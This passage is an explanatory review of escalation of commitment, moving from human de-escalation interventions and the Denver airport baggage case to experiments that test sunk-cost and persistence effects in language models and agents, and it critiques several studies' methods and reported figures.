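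An average weight of 0.3 can also be misleading. Soll and Larrick (2009) showed that people often keep their own estimate or average the two, and sometimes adopt the other person's outright. If seven people out of ten ignore the advice and three accept it completely, the average weight is 0.3 even though nobody moved 30% of the way. If the advice were to abandon a plan, those seven would carry on as before.

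Yaniv and Kleinberger suggest that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. If so, a warning should work better when it includes the evidence behind it. They also found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one, so a few false alarms could make people ignore an auditor who is usually right.

### Minimum targets set in advance

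A better warning can get people to stop, and so can a change in the conditions in which they decide. Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several ways of changing those conditions in a case about a brewing company. Participants chose which of two beers should get extra marketing money, learned that their choice was doing badly, and then divided a further budget between the two. Three of the techniques stood out for reducing investment in the failing beer.

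The first was to have people set a minimum target before any results came in and agree to reconsider the plan if the beer missed it. A manager who sees weak sales without having set a target can decide that they were only to be expected in the first year. Setting a target makes the manager say what would count as failure before there is anything to defend.

A well-chosen target can be as informative as a good adviser. Suppose 80% of plans that will fail miss the target, but only 10% of plans that will succeed miss it. Missing the target is then as strong a sign of failure as the developer's objection was, and should lower plan A's chance of success by the same amount. But this warning comes from a standard the decision-maker set.

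The target has to be demanding enough to catch failing plans. If it is so low that only 20% of failing plans miss it, people will carry on with the other 80%, perhaps with more confidence than before. People who are attached to a plan have a reason to choose a low target, or to lower it when the results arrive, so someone else should check the target before work starts and hold them to it afterwards.

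### Judging the process instead of the outcome

Simonson and Staw's second technique was to tell participants that others would judge them on how they made their decision, not on how it turned out. Judging managers by outcomes can encourage them to gamble. Suppose a failing project has a 10% chance of recovering, and its manager will get credit only if it does. Stopping would earn the manager no credit, so the manager does better to continue, however much of the company's money that costs. A manager who can earn credit for a careful decision to stop has less reason to continue.

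The argument is sensible, but the experimental support for it has weakened. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, a record of attempts to repeat Simonson and Staw's study, lists one replication, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021), and classes it as failed. Their first experiment followed the original materials and procedure as closely as possible, but did not reproduce the effects of judging people by process or by outcome. Their second experiment made participants even more accountable than the original had.

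That replication tested accountability, so it doesn't count against minimum targets. But accountability is the only part of Simonson and Staw's study that other researchers are recorded as having repeated, and the result did not replicate, which is a reason for caution about the rest.

### Lowering the threat of failure

The third technique was to make a bad result reflect less on the person who had made the choice. If people escalate to justify themselves, they should stop sooner when admitting a mistake is less threatening. Fox and Staw's insecure administrators had more to lose by admitting a mistake, and they escalated more.

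Evidence from outside the laboratory is less encouraging. Staw and Jerry Ross had advised organizations to reduce the risk attached to a project's failure, and to give later decisions about a project to someone other than the person who started it. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) tested both ideas in a working organization. They found conditional support for separating the responsibilities, but none for reducing the risk of failure. Making a project less risky is not quite the same as protecting a manager's reputation, so the finding about risk is only indirect evidence against Simonson and Staw's result.

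If failure has no consequences for managers, they may stop bad projects sooner but also start more of them.

### Spending limits

Heath (1995) argued that people set a mental budget for a project, track their spending and stop when they reach the limit, so having spent a lot does not always make them want to spend more. They escalate when they have not set a budget or when the spending is hard to track, for instance because it arrives in many small bills. His experiments supported this, including some in which participants made choices with real consequences.

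Heath also found that budgets can make people stop too early. Suppose someone has spent $90 on a project that needs another $20 to finish and will certainly pay $100 when it is complete. The owner should continue, because spending the $20 brings in $100. But the total cost would be $110, so an owner who has decided never to spend more than the project is worth will refuse, and will lose $90 instead of $10.

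This is also a sunk-cost error, because people let money already spent determine their choice, but here it leads them to quit. A limit therefore caps how much anyone can lose on a bad project, but it also ends some good projects just before they pay off.

The shop example shows why a limit cannot replace a warning. Suppose the agent had a limit of 50 steps for plan A. If the developer had no objection, the limit would stop the repair ten steps from the end, even though finishing it would be worth 60 − 10 = 50. If the developer objected at step 40, the limit would still allow ten more steps on a plan the agent should drop at once. A limit works best as a point at which someone reviews the plan's remaining costs and decides whether to let the plan continue.

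### Replacing the decision-maker

If people persist with a failing course of action to defend their own choices, someone who didn't make those choices should find it easier to stop. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) looked for this in nine years of records from 132 Californian banks. A bank sets money aside when it expects borrowers not to repay, and writes a loan off when it gives up on it. Both steps mean admitting that somebody lent badly. They found that banks set aside more money and wrote off more loans after turnover among senior managers.

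The result comes from real decisions with large sums at stake, which is its main advantage over a case about beer. But nobody assigned managers to banks at random. Bad loans may have driven managers out, in which case the losses would have appeared whoever took over. New managers also benefit from writing off loans quickly, because they can blame the losses on their predecessors and look better the following year. They may therefore acknowledge failure sooner than the old managers did without judging the loans any more accurately.

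Dunegan and colleagues' study of a working organization provides some further support for separating the two decisions. The laboratory evidence is less clear. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022), whose mixed results on Staw's finding came up earlier, set out to test whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation.

The choice of successor probably matters. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues argued in 2009 that people stick with a project because they preferred it from the start. If so, a new manager who would have made the same choice may be as slow to give it up. Organizations often appoint successors who share their predecessors' views. For a developer, the nearest equivalent to replacing the manager is to start a new copy of the agent without the old work in its context, but the same model may well favour the same diagnosis again.

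McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) found a different problem at a bank that had tried to prevent escalation. The bank's lenders rated how risky each borrower was. When a borrower's rating became bad enough, the bank monitored the loan more closely or gave it to a different manager. This appeared to partly work for the loans it reached, but lenders became reluctant to give borrowers a rating that would trigger these measures.

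Such a scheme can do more harm than good. Suppose 100 loans are failing, and closer monitoring would rescue half of those it reached. If lenders hid 40 of the failing loans for fear of losing control, monitoring would reach 60 and rescue 30. The hidden 40 would look healthier in the bank's records than they did before the scheme, and could keep growing. The scheme is weak because it relies on lenders to report that their own decisions have gone wrong. An independent review of a sample of loans would avoid this.

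### Denver's baggage system

Montealegre and Keil (2000) studied how the city of Denver gave up on the automated baggage system for its new airport. They divided the process into four phases: recognizing the problem, re-examining the plan, looking for an alternative and carrying out an exit.

1. In 1990, consultants told the city that an automated system for the whole airport would be too complex. The city went ahead anyway, and in 1992 it signed a contract with BAE Automated Systems for a $193 million network of computer-controlled carts. The airport was due to open in October 1993. Staff at Munich's airport warned that their own, simpler system had needed two years of testing.
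2. The system was not ready, so the city postponed the opening to December 1993, then to March 1994 and then to May.
3. In spring 1994, the city invited reporters to watch a test. Carts jammed and collided, and the system damaged suitcases and scattered clothes in front of the cameras.
4. In May, the city put off the opening indefinitely. The mayor, Wellington Webb, hired a German engineering firm, Logplan, to examine the system. Logplan tried to run one loop of track for an extended period, but jams and collisions cut the test short. It advised the city to build a conventional backup.
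5. In August, Webb announced a backup system of conveyor belts, tugs and carts, at a cost of about $50 million. The city also sought to make BAE pay for it.
6. The airport opened in February 1995, 16 months late. United Airlines used a reduced version of the automated system for its own concourse, and the other airlines used the conventional one.

By 1994, the delay was costing about $1 million a day, so the backup would pay for itself if it brought the opening forward by 50 days, whatever the city had already spent on the automated system. Comparing the two future costs made the decision much easier than asking whether the original investment had been a mistake.

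Denver kept part of the automated system when it built the backup, and United went on using its part until 2005. *Cutting Your Losses*, an article on how organizations get out of failing projects, counts this kind of change as de-escalation, which it defines as any reduction in commitment to an earlier course of action, whether by redirecting a project or ending it. Being able to keep part of the system may have made it easier for the city to change course, and blaming BAE may have made the change less embarrassing.

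The case also complicates the argument for replacing the decision-maker. Webb was mayor both when the city signed the contract with BAE and when it decided to build the backup. In between, the evidence in front of him changed, and so did who was assessing it. An outside opinion alone was not enough, since the city had overridden one in 1990. By the time Logplan reported, the system had failed in public, every month of delay cost money, and the consultants could point to an alternative that would work.

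One case cannot show whether the public failures, the outside reports or the expensive delays mattered most. Montealegre and Keil also chose a project whose leaders eventually changed course. Other cities may have kept going despite all three, and a study of Denver alone would miss them.

### Which interventions have the best evidence

The table ranks the interventions from the best supported to the worst. A dash means that the case for an intervention rests on experiments.

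| Intervention | In the laboratory | In the field |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the decision-maker | Mixed results | More losses recognized after turnover at 132 banks; conditional support from Dunegan and colleagues |
| Sending the warning through a trusted person | Two experiments by Nuijten and colleagues and a later replication agree | Auditors' own accounts |
| Spending limits | Heath's experiments, some with real consequences | — |
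| Minimum targets | One favourable study | — |
| Lowering the threat of failure | One favourable study | No support from Dunegan and colleagues |
| Judging the process | One favourable study, then a failed replication | — |

Replacing the decision-maker ranks first because it is the only intervention here with favourable results from working organizations. On laboratory evidence alone, using a trusted messenger would rank first, since the effect is large and has appeared in several experiments. But those experiments asked people what they would do about an imaginary project and told them in capital letters how trustworthy the messenger was, whereas a real auditor has to earn that trust over years.

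Spending limits rank above minimum targets because Heath tested limits with real consequences. A manager might still prefer a target, because it depends on how the project is going, while a limit depends only on what the project has cost. Judging the process ranks last because researchers tried to reproduce its effect and failed. It may still be a fair way to treat employees, but there is little reason to rely on it to stop a failing project.

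## Staw's investment task given to language models

In August 2025, Barkett and colleagues published results from 6,500 runs of Staw's investment case on OpenAI's o4-mini, split across four versions. The first follows Staw's design. In the others, the model acts as an adviser, discusses the decision with a copy of itself, or plays an executive whose money and reputation depend on the failing division. The researchers conclude that the model decides rationally on its own but escalates under social or personal pressure. The evidence for the first claim is much better than for the second.

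### The model as investor

As in Staw's experiment, the model either made the first investment itself or inherited it from a predecessor, then saw good or bad results and divided another $20 million between the divisions. The researchers ran each combination of responsibility and results 500 times. On average, the division with the earlier investment received these amounts out of the $20 million:

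| Who made the first investment | After good results | After bad results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $14.41 million | $4.65 million |
| Another executive | $14.19 million | $5.18 million |

After bad results, the model gave the division about a quarter of the money, regardless of who had chosen it. The responsibility effect was also the reverse of Staw's. The model gave a failing division $0.53 million less when the model had chosen it, whereas Staw's participants gave $3.6 million more when they had made the choice.

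The reversal is statistically clear but too small to mean much. The gap is less than 3% of the budget, and it comes to half a standard deviation only because the model's answers varied so little. The two conditions also differed in more than responsibility. Staw's participants signed the case papers, but in the high-responsibility condition the researchers instead told the model that senior management was watching its performance and that its job depended on sound judgment. That warning alone could have moved the model slightly further towards the division with the better figures.

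The divisions' results mattered far more. In Staw's case, one division recovers while the other declines. The left-hand column shows how much the recovering division got when it had also received the earlier money. When the earlier money had gone to the declining division, the recovering division got $20 million minus the amount in the right-hand column, which comes to $15.35 million and $14.82 million. In all four groups, the recovering division got between 71% and 77% of the money. A model that ignored the first investment and put about three-quarters of the budget into whichever division was doing better would produce almost the same table.

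Barkett and colleagues call this "rational divestment", which is a generous term because the case can justify investing in either division. Following the trend is a reasonable guess, not the correct answer. But the experiment shows that a language model need not reproduce the pattern that made the case famous, even though its training text probably contains many descriptions of it.

### The model as adviser

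In the second version, a vice president makes the first investment without consulting the model, sees the results and then asks its advice on a plan for the next $20 million. The plan is either to reinvest in the same division or to move to the other one. The model supported the plan in these shares of trials, with 500 trials for each figure:

| The vice president's plan | After good results | After bad results |
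|---|---|---|
| Reinvest in the same division | 5.6% | 0% |
| Move to the other division | 85.8% | 12.6% |

Barkett and colleagues report that the model supported escalation in 520 of 2,000 cases (26%). But that total counts support for either plan, and in 492 of the 520 cases the model supported moving the money. The other 28 all followed good results, so if these figures are taken at face value, the model never backed putting more money into a failing division.

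That zero is hard to take at face value given the rest of the table. The model apparently approved of moving away from a recovering division in 85.8% of trials, but from a declining one in only 12.6%. The researchers label the plan to move "rational" in both cases, but moving away from the recovering division is the opposite of what the same model did as an investor.

A scoring error might explain this. If the figures counted rejections instead of support, three of the four would make sense. The model would usually have rejected leaving a recovering division, and usually accepted staying with a recovering one or leaving a declining one. But it would also have accepted every proposal to reinvest in a declining division. If the labels for good and bad results were swapped, three figures would again make sense, and the model would have supported reinvesting in a declining division only 5.6%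 of the time. But it would never have supported staying with a recovering one. Neither correction makes sense of all four figures, and the two lead to opposite conclusions about escalation. The paper links to the experiments and results, where the scoring rule should settle the question. Without an explanation, the adviser study is not good evidence that the model resists escalation.

### Two copies in discussion

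The third version is meant to create a longer commitment than a single reply allows. Two copies of the model exchange three rounds of messages before a final decision. All 500 trials involve high responsibility and bad results. When one copy played a vice president with the final say and the other an assistant, the researchers counted escalation in 115 of 249 trials (46.2%). When the two were peers deciding together, they counted it in 249 of 251 (99.2%).

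This is a startling change from the first study, where the model on its own never gave its failing division more than $8 million of the $20 million. Unfortunately, the allocations that would help to explain it are missing. The paper gives the average share of money for Consumer Products as 0.462 in the first group, 0.992 in the second and 0.487 overall. An overall average has to lie where the group sizes put it:

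(249 × 0.462 + 251 × 0.992) / 500 ≈ 0.728

That figure, 72.8%, is the overall escalation rate. The two group figures also match the groups' escalation rates, so someone seems to have entered those rates in the column for shares. The reported chi-squared statistic follows from the escalation counts, so the difference between the groups isn't an arithmetic error. But without the real shares, readers can't tell how much money a model had to put into the failing division for a trial to count as escalation.

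It isn't clear why a model that otherwise invests cautiously would escalate almost every time when it talks to a copy of itself. Running the same discussions about a recovering division, with the same scoring, would help show whether the conversation caused the result or whether it came from how the researchers classified the outcomes. Until that is done, the 99.2% escalation rate is a reason to repeat the study, but a poor basis for the researchers' warning that groups of agents may reinforce each other's bad decisions.

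### An executive with reasons to persist

In the fourth version, the model plays a vice president of finance who has championed one division for over two decades. That division is declining while a competing one gains ground. The character's stock options depend on the failing division, his job and reputation are at risk, he is going through a divorce, and he has a child's college tuition to pay. The prompt mentions his legacy and asks him to weigh the decision as a leader confronting sunk costs. Over 2,000 trials, the model gave the failing division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget.

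The study has no control condition, so Barkett and colleagues compare this with an even split. That baseline is probably too high, since the same model gave a failing division about a quarter of the money in the first study. So the prompt very likely had a large effect, but we don't know which part of the prompt caused it.

The stock options alone could explain why the model funds the failing division. A man whose wealth depends on a division has a selfish reason to fund it, much like the insecure administrators in Fox and Staw's experiment, and a model that plays him convincingly will do so. A control could tie his options and his job to the competing division but keep his history of championing the failing one. If he still put most of the money into the failing division, his attachment to it would explain the choice better than self-interest.

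The answers are also suspiciously alike. The lower quartile and the median are both 64.61%, so at least a quarter of the trials gave exactly that figure. The upper quartile and the maximum are both 83.60%, so at least another quarter gave that one. The first figure comes to $32.305 million, which is a strange amount to appear hundreds of times. Whatever caused the repetition, 2,000 answers this repetitive contain much less information than 2,000 independent decisions, but the researchers' statistical tests treat them as independent.

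### Changing only whose decision it was

A simpler test of responsibility describes the same mistake twice and changes only who made it. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, included such a test among 30 that they ran on 20 models. Each model read about a past business decision and evidence that someone should have decided differently. It then rated its intention to change the decision from 0% to 100%. One version attributed the decision to the model and the other to someone else. The score is in effect:

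score = (intention to change another's decision − intention to change own) / the larger of the two

If a model gave 80% for someone else's decision and 70% for its own, it would score 0.125. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, averaged 0.12. That is a small effect in the same direction as in humans, and in the opposite direction to o4-mini's later result in Staw's case. Escalation ranks 21st in strength among the 30 biases. All the models are now old, so the study's design is more useful than its scores.

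Two of its other tests are relevant to whether models update. In one, a model reads three points for option A and a conclusion that A is clearly better, then three points for option B. The researchers also reverse the order, so a model that weighs the evidence evenly should not consistently prefer the option it read about first. GPT-4o scored 0.33, which means it tended to stay with the first option. It had invested nothing in that option, which suggests that a model can underweight new evidence even without a sunk cost.

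The other test concerns the disposition effect, the tendency of investors to sell winners too early and hold on to losers too long. On average, the models strongly tended to do the reverse, keeping winners and selling losers. This fits how readily o4-mini moved money out of a declining division, and suggests that models may generally favor whatever is doing well.

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reused the dataset on three models and described it as covering sunk costs. The escalation test varies who made the decision, not how much they spent, so it doesn't measure sunk costs.

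### Gambling to recover a loss

Whyte's explanation of escalation depends on how people treat losses. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put classic questions about risk and evidence to models from four companies. In the first of a pair from Kahneman and Tversky, you receive $1,000 and choose between a certain $500 more and an even chance of another $1,000. In the second, you receive $2,000 and choose between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. The possible final amounts are the same in both questions, but most people take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second.

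Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, such as this pair. Claude 3 Opus matched the human pattern on four of the six questions, compared with one for the older Claude 2. On questions about judging evidence, larger and newer models gave less human-like answers and were more often correct. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got only two right.

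Both trends may not carry over to projects, because the questions are about risk and evidence in general, and o4-mini showed no sign of gambling on the failing division when it played Staw's investor. If they did carry over, a more capable model would be better at detecting that its plan was failing but more likely to gamble on rescuing it.

### A game in which switching has a price

In all these tests, the earlier investment is a sentence or two in a story. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a game in which players build up progress through their own choices and lose it if they change course. The player fills fishing nets with crabs, octopuses or fish, and each net can hold only one kind. Every turn brings a new offer for each animal. Taking the same animal again adds to the net, while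 switching to another empties it first.

Suppose a net can hold 100 animals and already contains 40 crabs. If the offers remain at 5 crabs or 15 fish a turn, finishing with crabs will take 12 more turns and starting again with fish will take 7, so the player should throw away the crabs. With 80 crabs in the net, finishing would take only 4 turns, so the player should continue.

The researchers calculated how much better abandoning the current animal had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. This indifference point is 0 for an ideal player, positive for one who persists too long and negative for one who switches too soon. They ran each model 40 times and compared it with people who had played the original version:

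| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Too few switches to calculate | Fewer than people |

Gemini and Qwen persisted about as much as people did, and GPT-5 persisted more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never switched in 30 of its 40 games and switched once in each of the other ten. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments to predict human choices, gave up too easily.

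This is better evidence of excessive persistence than the investment studies provide, because the models made the earlier choices themselves and the measure accounts for the legitimate value of a partly filled net. But models that score like people may do so for different reasons. Qwen filled fewer nets than people partly because it chose worse alternatives when it did switch, and Molinaro and colleagues think it resembles people because it played poorly in general. They also warn that Gemini may have been trained on the original data, which the earlier researchers had published.

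Claude's fixation may have little to do with what was in the net. In the paper's main experiment, players chose a potion to brew, guessed the ingredients and saw whether they had succeeded. They lost nothing by switching potions, yet Claude chose the same potion as on the previous turn 93% of the time and got the recipe right on only 7% of turns. People repeated their choice 54% of the time and succeeded on 40% of turns. Claude may simply be copying its own recent behaviour, which in the net game would look just like attachment to a sunk cost. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by letting the player keep the contents of an abandoned net and seeing whether it switches more often.

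### What short stories leave out

Staw's case is a standard example in its field, so a model may recognise it. This could bias its answer in either direction, since it may have learned both how Staw's participants behaved and the usual advice to ignore sunk costs. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested for this by running classic experiments with and without their names in the prompt, and with either the textbook material or an invented equivalent.

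Recognizing an experiment can change a model's behavior a great deal. In a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, the other participants all give the same obviously wrong answer before the model replies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never went along with them when the prompt described an ordinary group task, but it did so 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. In some replies it gave the right answer and then switched to the group's.

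Sunk costs had almost no effect on the same model. Mentioning an earlier investment changed its willingness to continue by at most 1.9 percentage points in any condition, compared with about 35 points in people, and naming the experiment made no difference. Bose also cites tests by Pagliaro in which eight other models showed weak or negligible sunk-cost effects. So o4-mini's restraint in the first study was not unusual for a model reading a short business case.

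However, Bose's stories state that continuing has poor prospects and that stopping is more cost-effective. This removes the ambiguity that Bowen thought kept people investing. The developer's warning in the shop example doesn't give the agent that certainty.

A short story also gives the model almost no work to abandon. In Staw's case, o4-mini only picked one of two similar divisions for the first investment, which is far less than 40 steps of repair work. The dead-end histories that Xiao and Yu use are closer to a long task.

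No one corrects the model in these experiments, either. The model gets bad news as company results, a description of a past mistake or a better offer of fish. In the adviser study, the model itself could have given a warning. These studies therefore can't show a deaf effect, or whether a model that shifts money sensibly between imaginary divisions would stop editing the wrong file when a developer told it to.

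## Whether failed work in the context keeps an agent on the same path

Xiao and Yu's search experiment is the closest test of whether failed work keeps an agent going in the same direction. It compares dead-end histories with neutral ones. Dead-end histories made eight of the nine models tested less likely to change direction, though the effect was modest for most of them.

### Ten steps along the wrong trail

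The experiment uses 200 invented worlds, each with 19 to 29 documents of about 17 words. In one world, the question is which organization the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. Four documents lead to the answer, Cobalt Laboratories. The curator came from the Halcyon Observatory delegation, and Dagny Hollman led that delegation and served as curator. She left in 1951 to start an organization in Harrowgate, and Cobalt Laboratories opened there that year with her as founding director. Other documents lead from the Trials' organizing committee to Ilsa Kalvane and then to Meridian Analytics, which is unrelated to the answer.

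The dead-end history follows the Kalvane trail for ten steps, written in the format of the agent's own tool calls. The neutral history turns up unrelated people and organizations. The agent then has its 12 calls, and it counts as switching if any of its searches returns mostly documents from the productive route.

With no history, every model switched in every world. With ten steps of history, they switched in these shares of trials:

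| Model | Neutral history | Dead-end history |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 87% | 23.5% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% |

For Qwen3-Next, a model from Alibaba, the total drop splits into the effect of length and the effect of the dead end:

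100 − 23.5 = (100 − 87) + (87 − 23.5)

76.5 = 13 + 63.5

Qwen lost 13 percentage points from having any history of that length, and a further 63.5 from the dead end. The other eight models lost nothing from length. Seven of them lost between 3.6 and 17.4 points from the dead end, and MiniMax lost nothing. A more capable model doesn't necessarily lose less, since Opus 5 lost about twice as much as the smaller Claude models.

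The experiment is good evidence that the content of a history matters, but weak evidence that its length doesn't. Ten short searches take up very little of a modern model's context, and the task is so easy that models without a history always switched, so a slight loss of attention wouldn't show up in the results.

Some of the agents that failed to switch may also have stopped early. If an agent reads the history, decides that Meridian Analytics must be the answer and gives it without searching, it counts as not having switched. Jumping to a conclusion this way is a different fault from spending 12 calls on the Kalvane trail.

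The prompt may contribute too. After the fabricated steps, a user message asks the agent to continue its investigation "from where you left off", which an agent could reasonably take as a request to follow up the latest lead. The history also contains no report of failure. The searches return real documents, and the agent has to work out that these don't help the investigation. This feedback is closer to the ambiguous results that Bowen thought kept people investing than to a developer's message that the diagnosis is wrong.

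### Whether effort or ownership explains the effect

If agents stay on the trail because of the effort already spent on it, they should switch less often as that effort grows. Xiao and Yu tested this with histories of two, five and ten dead-end steps. Qwen switched much less often after just two steps, while the other models showed smaller drops or none. Two searches take little effort, so Qwen's result better fits a simpler explanation, that the names already in its context determine what it searches for next.

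Agents also lose nothing by leaving the Kalvane trail, because they have no partial progress on it. In the game Molinaro and colleagues used, switching meant emptying a partly filled net.

In Bose's sunk-cost test, by contrast, the model read about an earlier investment but saw none of the work it paid for, and the investment had almost no effect. Bose used a different model, so the comparison is loose, but together the two studies suggest that failed work affects a model mainly through the text it leaves in the context, and that knowing about the investment adds little.

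To test for self-justification, Xiao and Yu presented the dead-end steps as either the agent's own notes or a previous assistant's. None of the ten models showed a detectable difference in how often they switched. Qwen switched 8 points less often when the notes were presented as a previous assistant's. This was the largest difference and the opposite of the prediction, but it could be chance. For eight of the models, the results rule out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction.

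This counts against a version of self-justification in which labeling work as the agent's own is enough to make the agent persist with it. However, the test may have been unable to detect an effect in at least three models. Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol showed a difference of exactly zero, with the same margin of error as in comparisons where both groups switched every time, so they probably switched in every trial, whoever the notes came from.

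If so, the dead end no longer hindered Opus 5 when it appeared as notes instead of tool calls. This may be because a record of tool calls gives the model a pattern to continue, or because it is more convincing evidence that the agent did the work itself. Changing the label on the notes can't distinguish between these explanations, so a stronger sense of ownership could still matter.

In a smaller, exploratory test, the agents did the failed work themselves. Xiao and Yu rigged the first five searches to favor dead-end documents, then let the search tool work normally for the rest of the 12 calls. Opus 5 almost always got past the rigged searches. In the trials where the agents got past them, Opus 5 switched 85% of the time and MiniMax 99%.

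Qwen switched in 24 of the 25 trials (96%) where it got past the rigged searches, compared with 23.5% after a fabricated history. But it never got that far in the other 175 trials, so the 25 may be the ones where the early results looked least like an answer. Haiku 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, switching in 49% of the 76 trials where it got past the rigged searches, compared with 93% after a fabricated history, though it had at most seven calls left to switch. So an agent's response to a fabricated history doesn't reliably predict its response to its own failed work.

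### Starting from a wrong guess

An agent may also start on the wrong path because someone suggested it. In another set of worlds, a user asks who wrote a work, offers a wrong guess and asks the agent to check it. Three firsthand records from the time name the right author, and three later records name the wrong one. The agent has eight calls.

The wrong guess lowered accuracy by 15 to 44 points in six of nine models. Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 4.6 lost no detectable accuracy. The six that did went wrong at different stages:

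- GPT-5.6 Luna searched in the wrong place. The share of its searches that contained the suggested name rose from 14% to 79%, and it found a record supporting the right author in only 20.5% of trials, down from 76%.
- Qwen usually found such a record but often didn't open it. It opened one in 25.5% of trials, compared with 58% when the user made no guess.
- MiniMax usually opened one and often gave the wrong answer anyway. Among the trials where it opened a record supporting the right author, its rate of choosing the wrong one rose from 23% to 45%.

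For example, an agent repairing the shop's payment code might never run a test that could contradict its diagnosis, might run one without reading the full output, or might read the output and carry on regardless.

The models most misled by a wrong guess were not always the ones held back by a dead-end history. A dead-end history did not hold MiniMax back, but a wrong guess lowered its accuracy by 21.5 points. Opus 5 showed the opposite pattern. Stubbornness therefore shouldn't be treated as a single trait.

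Xiao and Yu also asked models to state their own hypothesis before searching. This changed accuracy much less than a user's wrong guess did, and the only detectable change was a 9.5-point improvement for GLM-5. That gives little support to the idea that models stick to a view because it is their own. But the comparison is limited because the models' hypotheses differed from the users' guesses and could be right. A user's wrong guess may also affect accuracy because the model defers to the user.

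The researchers then tried two instructions to counteract the wrong guess. One told the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. The other told it to open at least one source supporting each candidate it had seen. Accuracy changed by these numbers of percentage points:

| Model | Search for contrary evidence | Read a source for each candidate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +40.0 | +21.0 |
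| GLM-5 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |

The instruction to search for contrary evidence worked better in every model that improved. One likely reason is that the other instruction only requires an agent to read about candidates it has already seen, so the agent can follow it without ever finding a second candidate.

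Reading more contrary evidence did not always help. When told to search for it, MiniMax opened more documents supporting the right author but became less accurate. GLM-5 improved by 30 points while opening hardly any more of them, so the instruction may have changed how the model weighed what it read. Xiao and Yu did not test either instruction on dead-end histories, so these gains may not carry over to an agent already on a failing path.

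### How errors lead to more errors

Language models learn to predict how a text continues. If the text so far is full of mistakes, another mistake may be a likely continuation. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that requires no planning. The model receives a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn it reads a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

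All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the models in this part of the study, had less than an even chance of having made no mistakes. Some decline is inevitable in a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes t steps without an error with probability p^t. The number of steps at which that chance falls to one half is:

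H = ln 0.5 / ln p

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 98%, the number of steps falls to about 34. These figures hold only if accuracy per step stays constant, but Sinha and colleagues found that it fell as the task went on.

To see whether length or earlier mistakes caused this, the researchers rewrote the models' past answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. They scored only the latest addition, so a model lost no marks for inheriting a wrong total. If the history gives a total of 50 when it should be 47, and the next word is worth 10, then 60 counts as correct.

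Accuracy on turn 100 still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The largest models in this test, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect after a history with no errors, so length alone wasn't a problem for them. But their accuracy also fell when the history contained mistakes.

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, did much better. Qwen3 models with this feature turned on were just as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training with rewards for correct answers may make a model less inclined to continue whatever pattern it sees. The set-up also removes the working from earlier turns, which they suggest may lead the model to approach each turn afresh. When they read the working, they found the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

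Reasoning doesn't protect models as well when the earlier mistakes concern the problem they are still trying to solve. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 reasoning models math, science, coding and puzzle problems with one or two wrong attempts at each, and told them to check each attempt before writing a new solution. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 points compared with solving the problems from scratch. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one wrong attempt lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 52% to 18%. Stronger models lost much less. On the same problems, Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99% and GPT-5 at about 88%, though GPT-5 lost 6 points on problems from the following year.

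Cheng and colleagues also tested telling the model in the prompt that the attempt was wrong and warning it not to copy it. Accuracy still fell substantially on most tasks. Some models recovered when they had themselves correctly judged the attempt to be wrong, but gpt-oss-20b remained far less accurate. When that model revised its answers over several rounds, it gradually got worse, whereas taking the most common answer from several independent attempts improved its results.

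In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers using arithmetic to make 24. The researchers represented each solution as a tree of operations and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. After reading a wrong attempt, models wrote solutions closer to it than the ones they wrote from scratch, even when the prompt said the attempt was wrong. The attempts came from the three strongest open models on each task, so most of the models were following another model's mistake, and self-justification can't explain why their solutions were closer to it.

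The difference between these results probably comes from the tasks. In the running sum, a model can do each new addition without referring to how it handled the earlier ones. A model checking a wrong solution has to read it, and may then reuse parts of it. An agent that has half rewritten the shop's payment code is in a similar position, because it has to look at what it has done to fix the code.

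Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that across six very small models, each with at most 1.7 billion parameters, seeing a tool call return an error made the model more likely to repeat that call. When the models had to choose from a fixed set of calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

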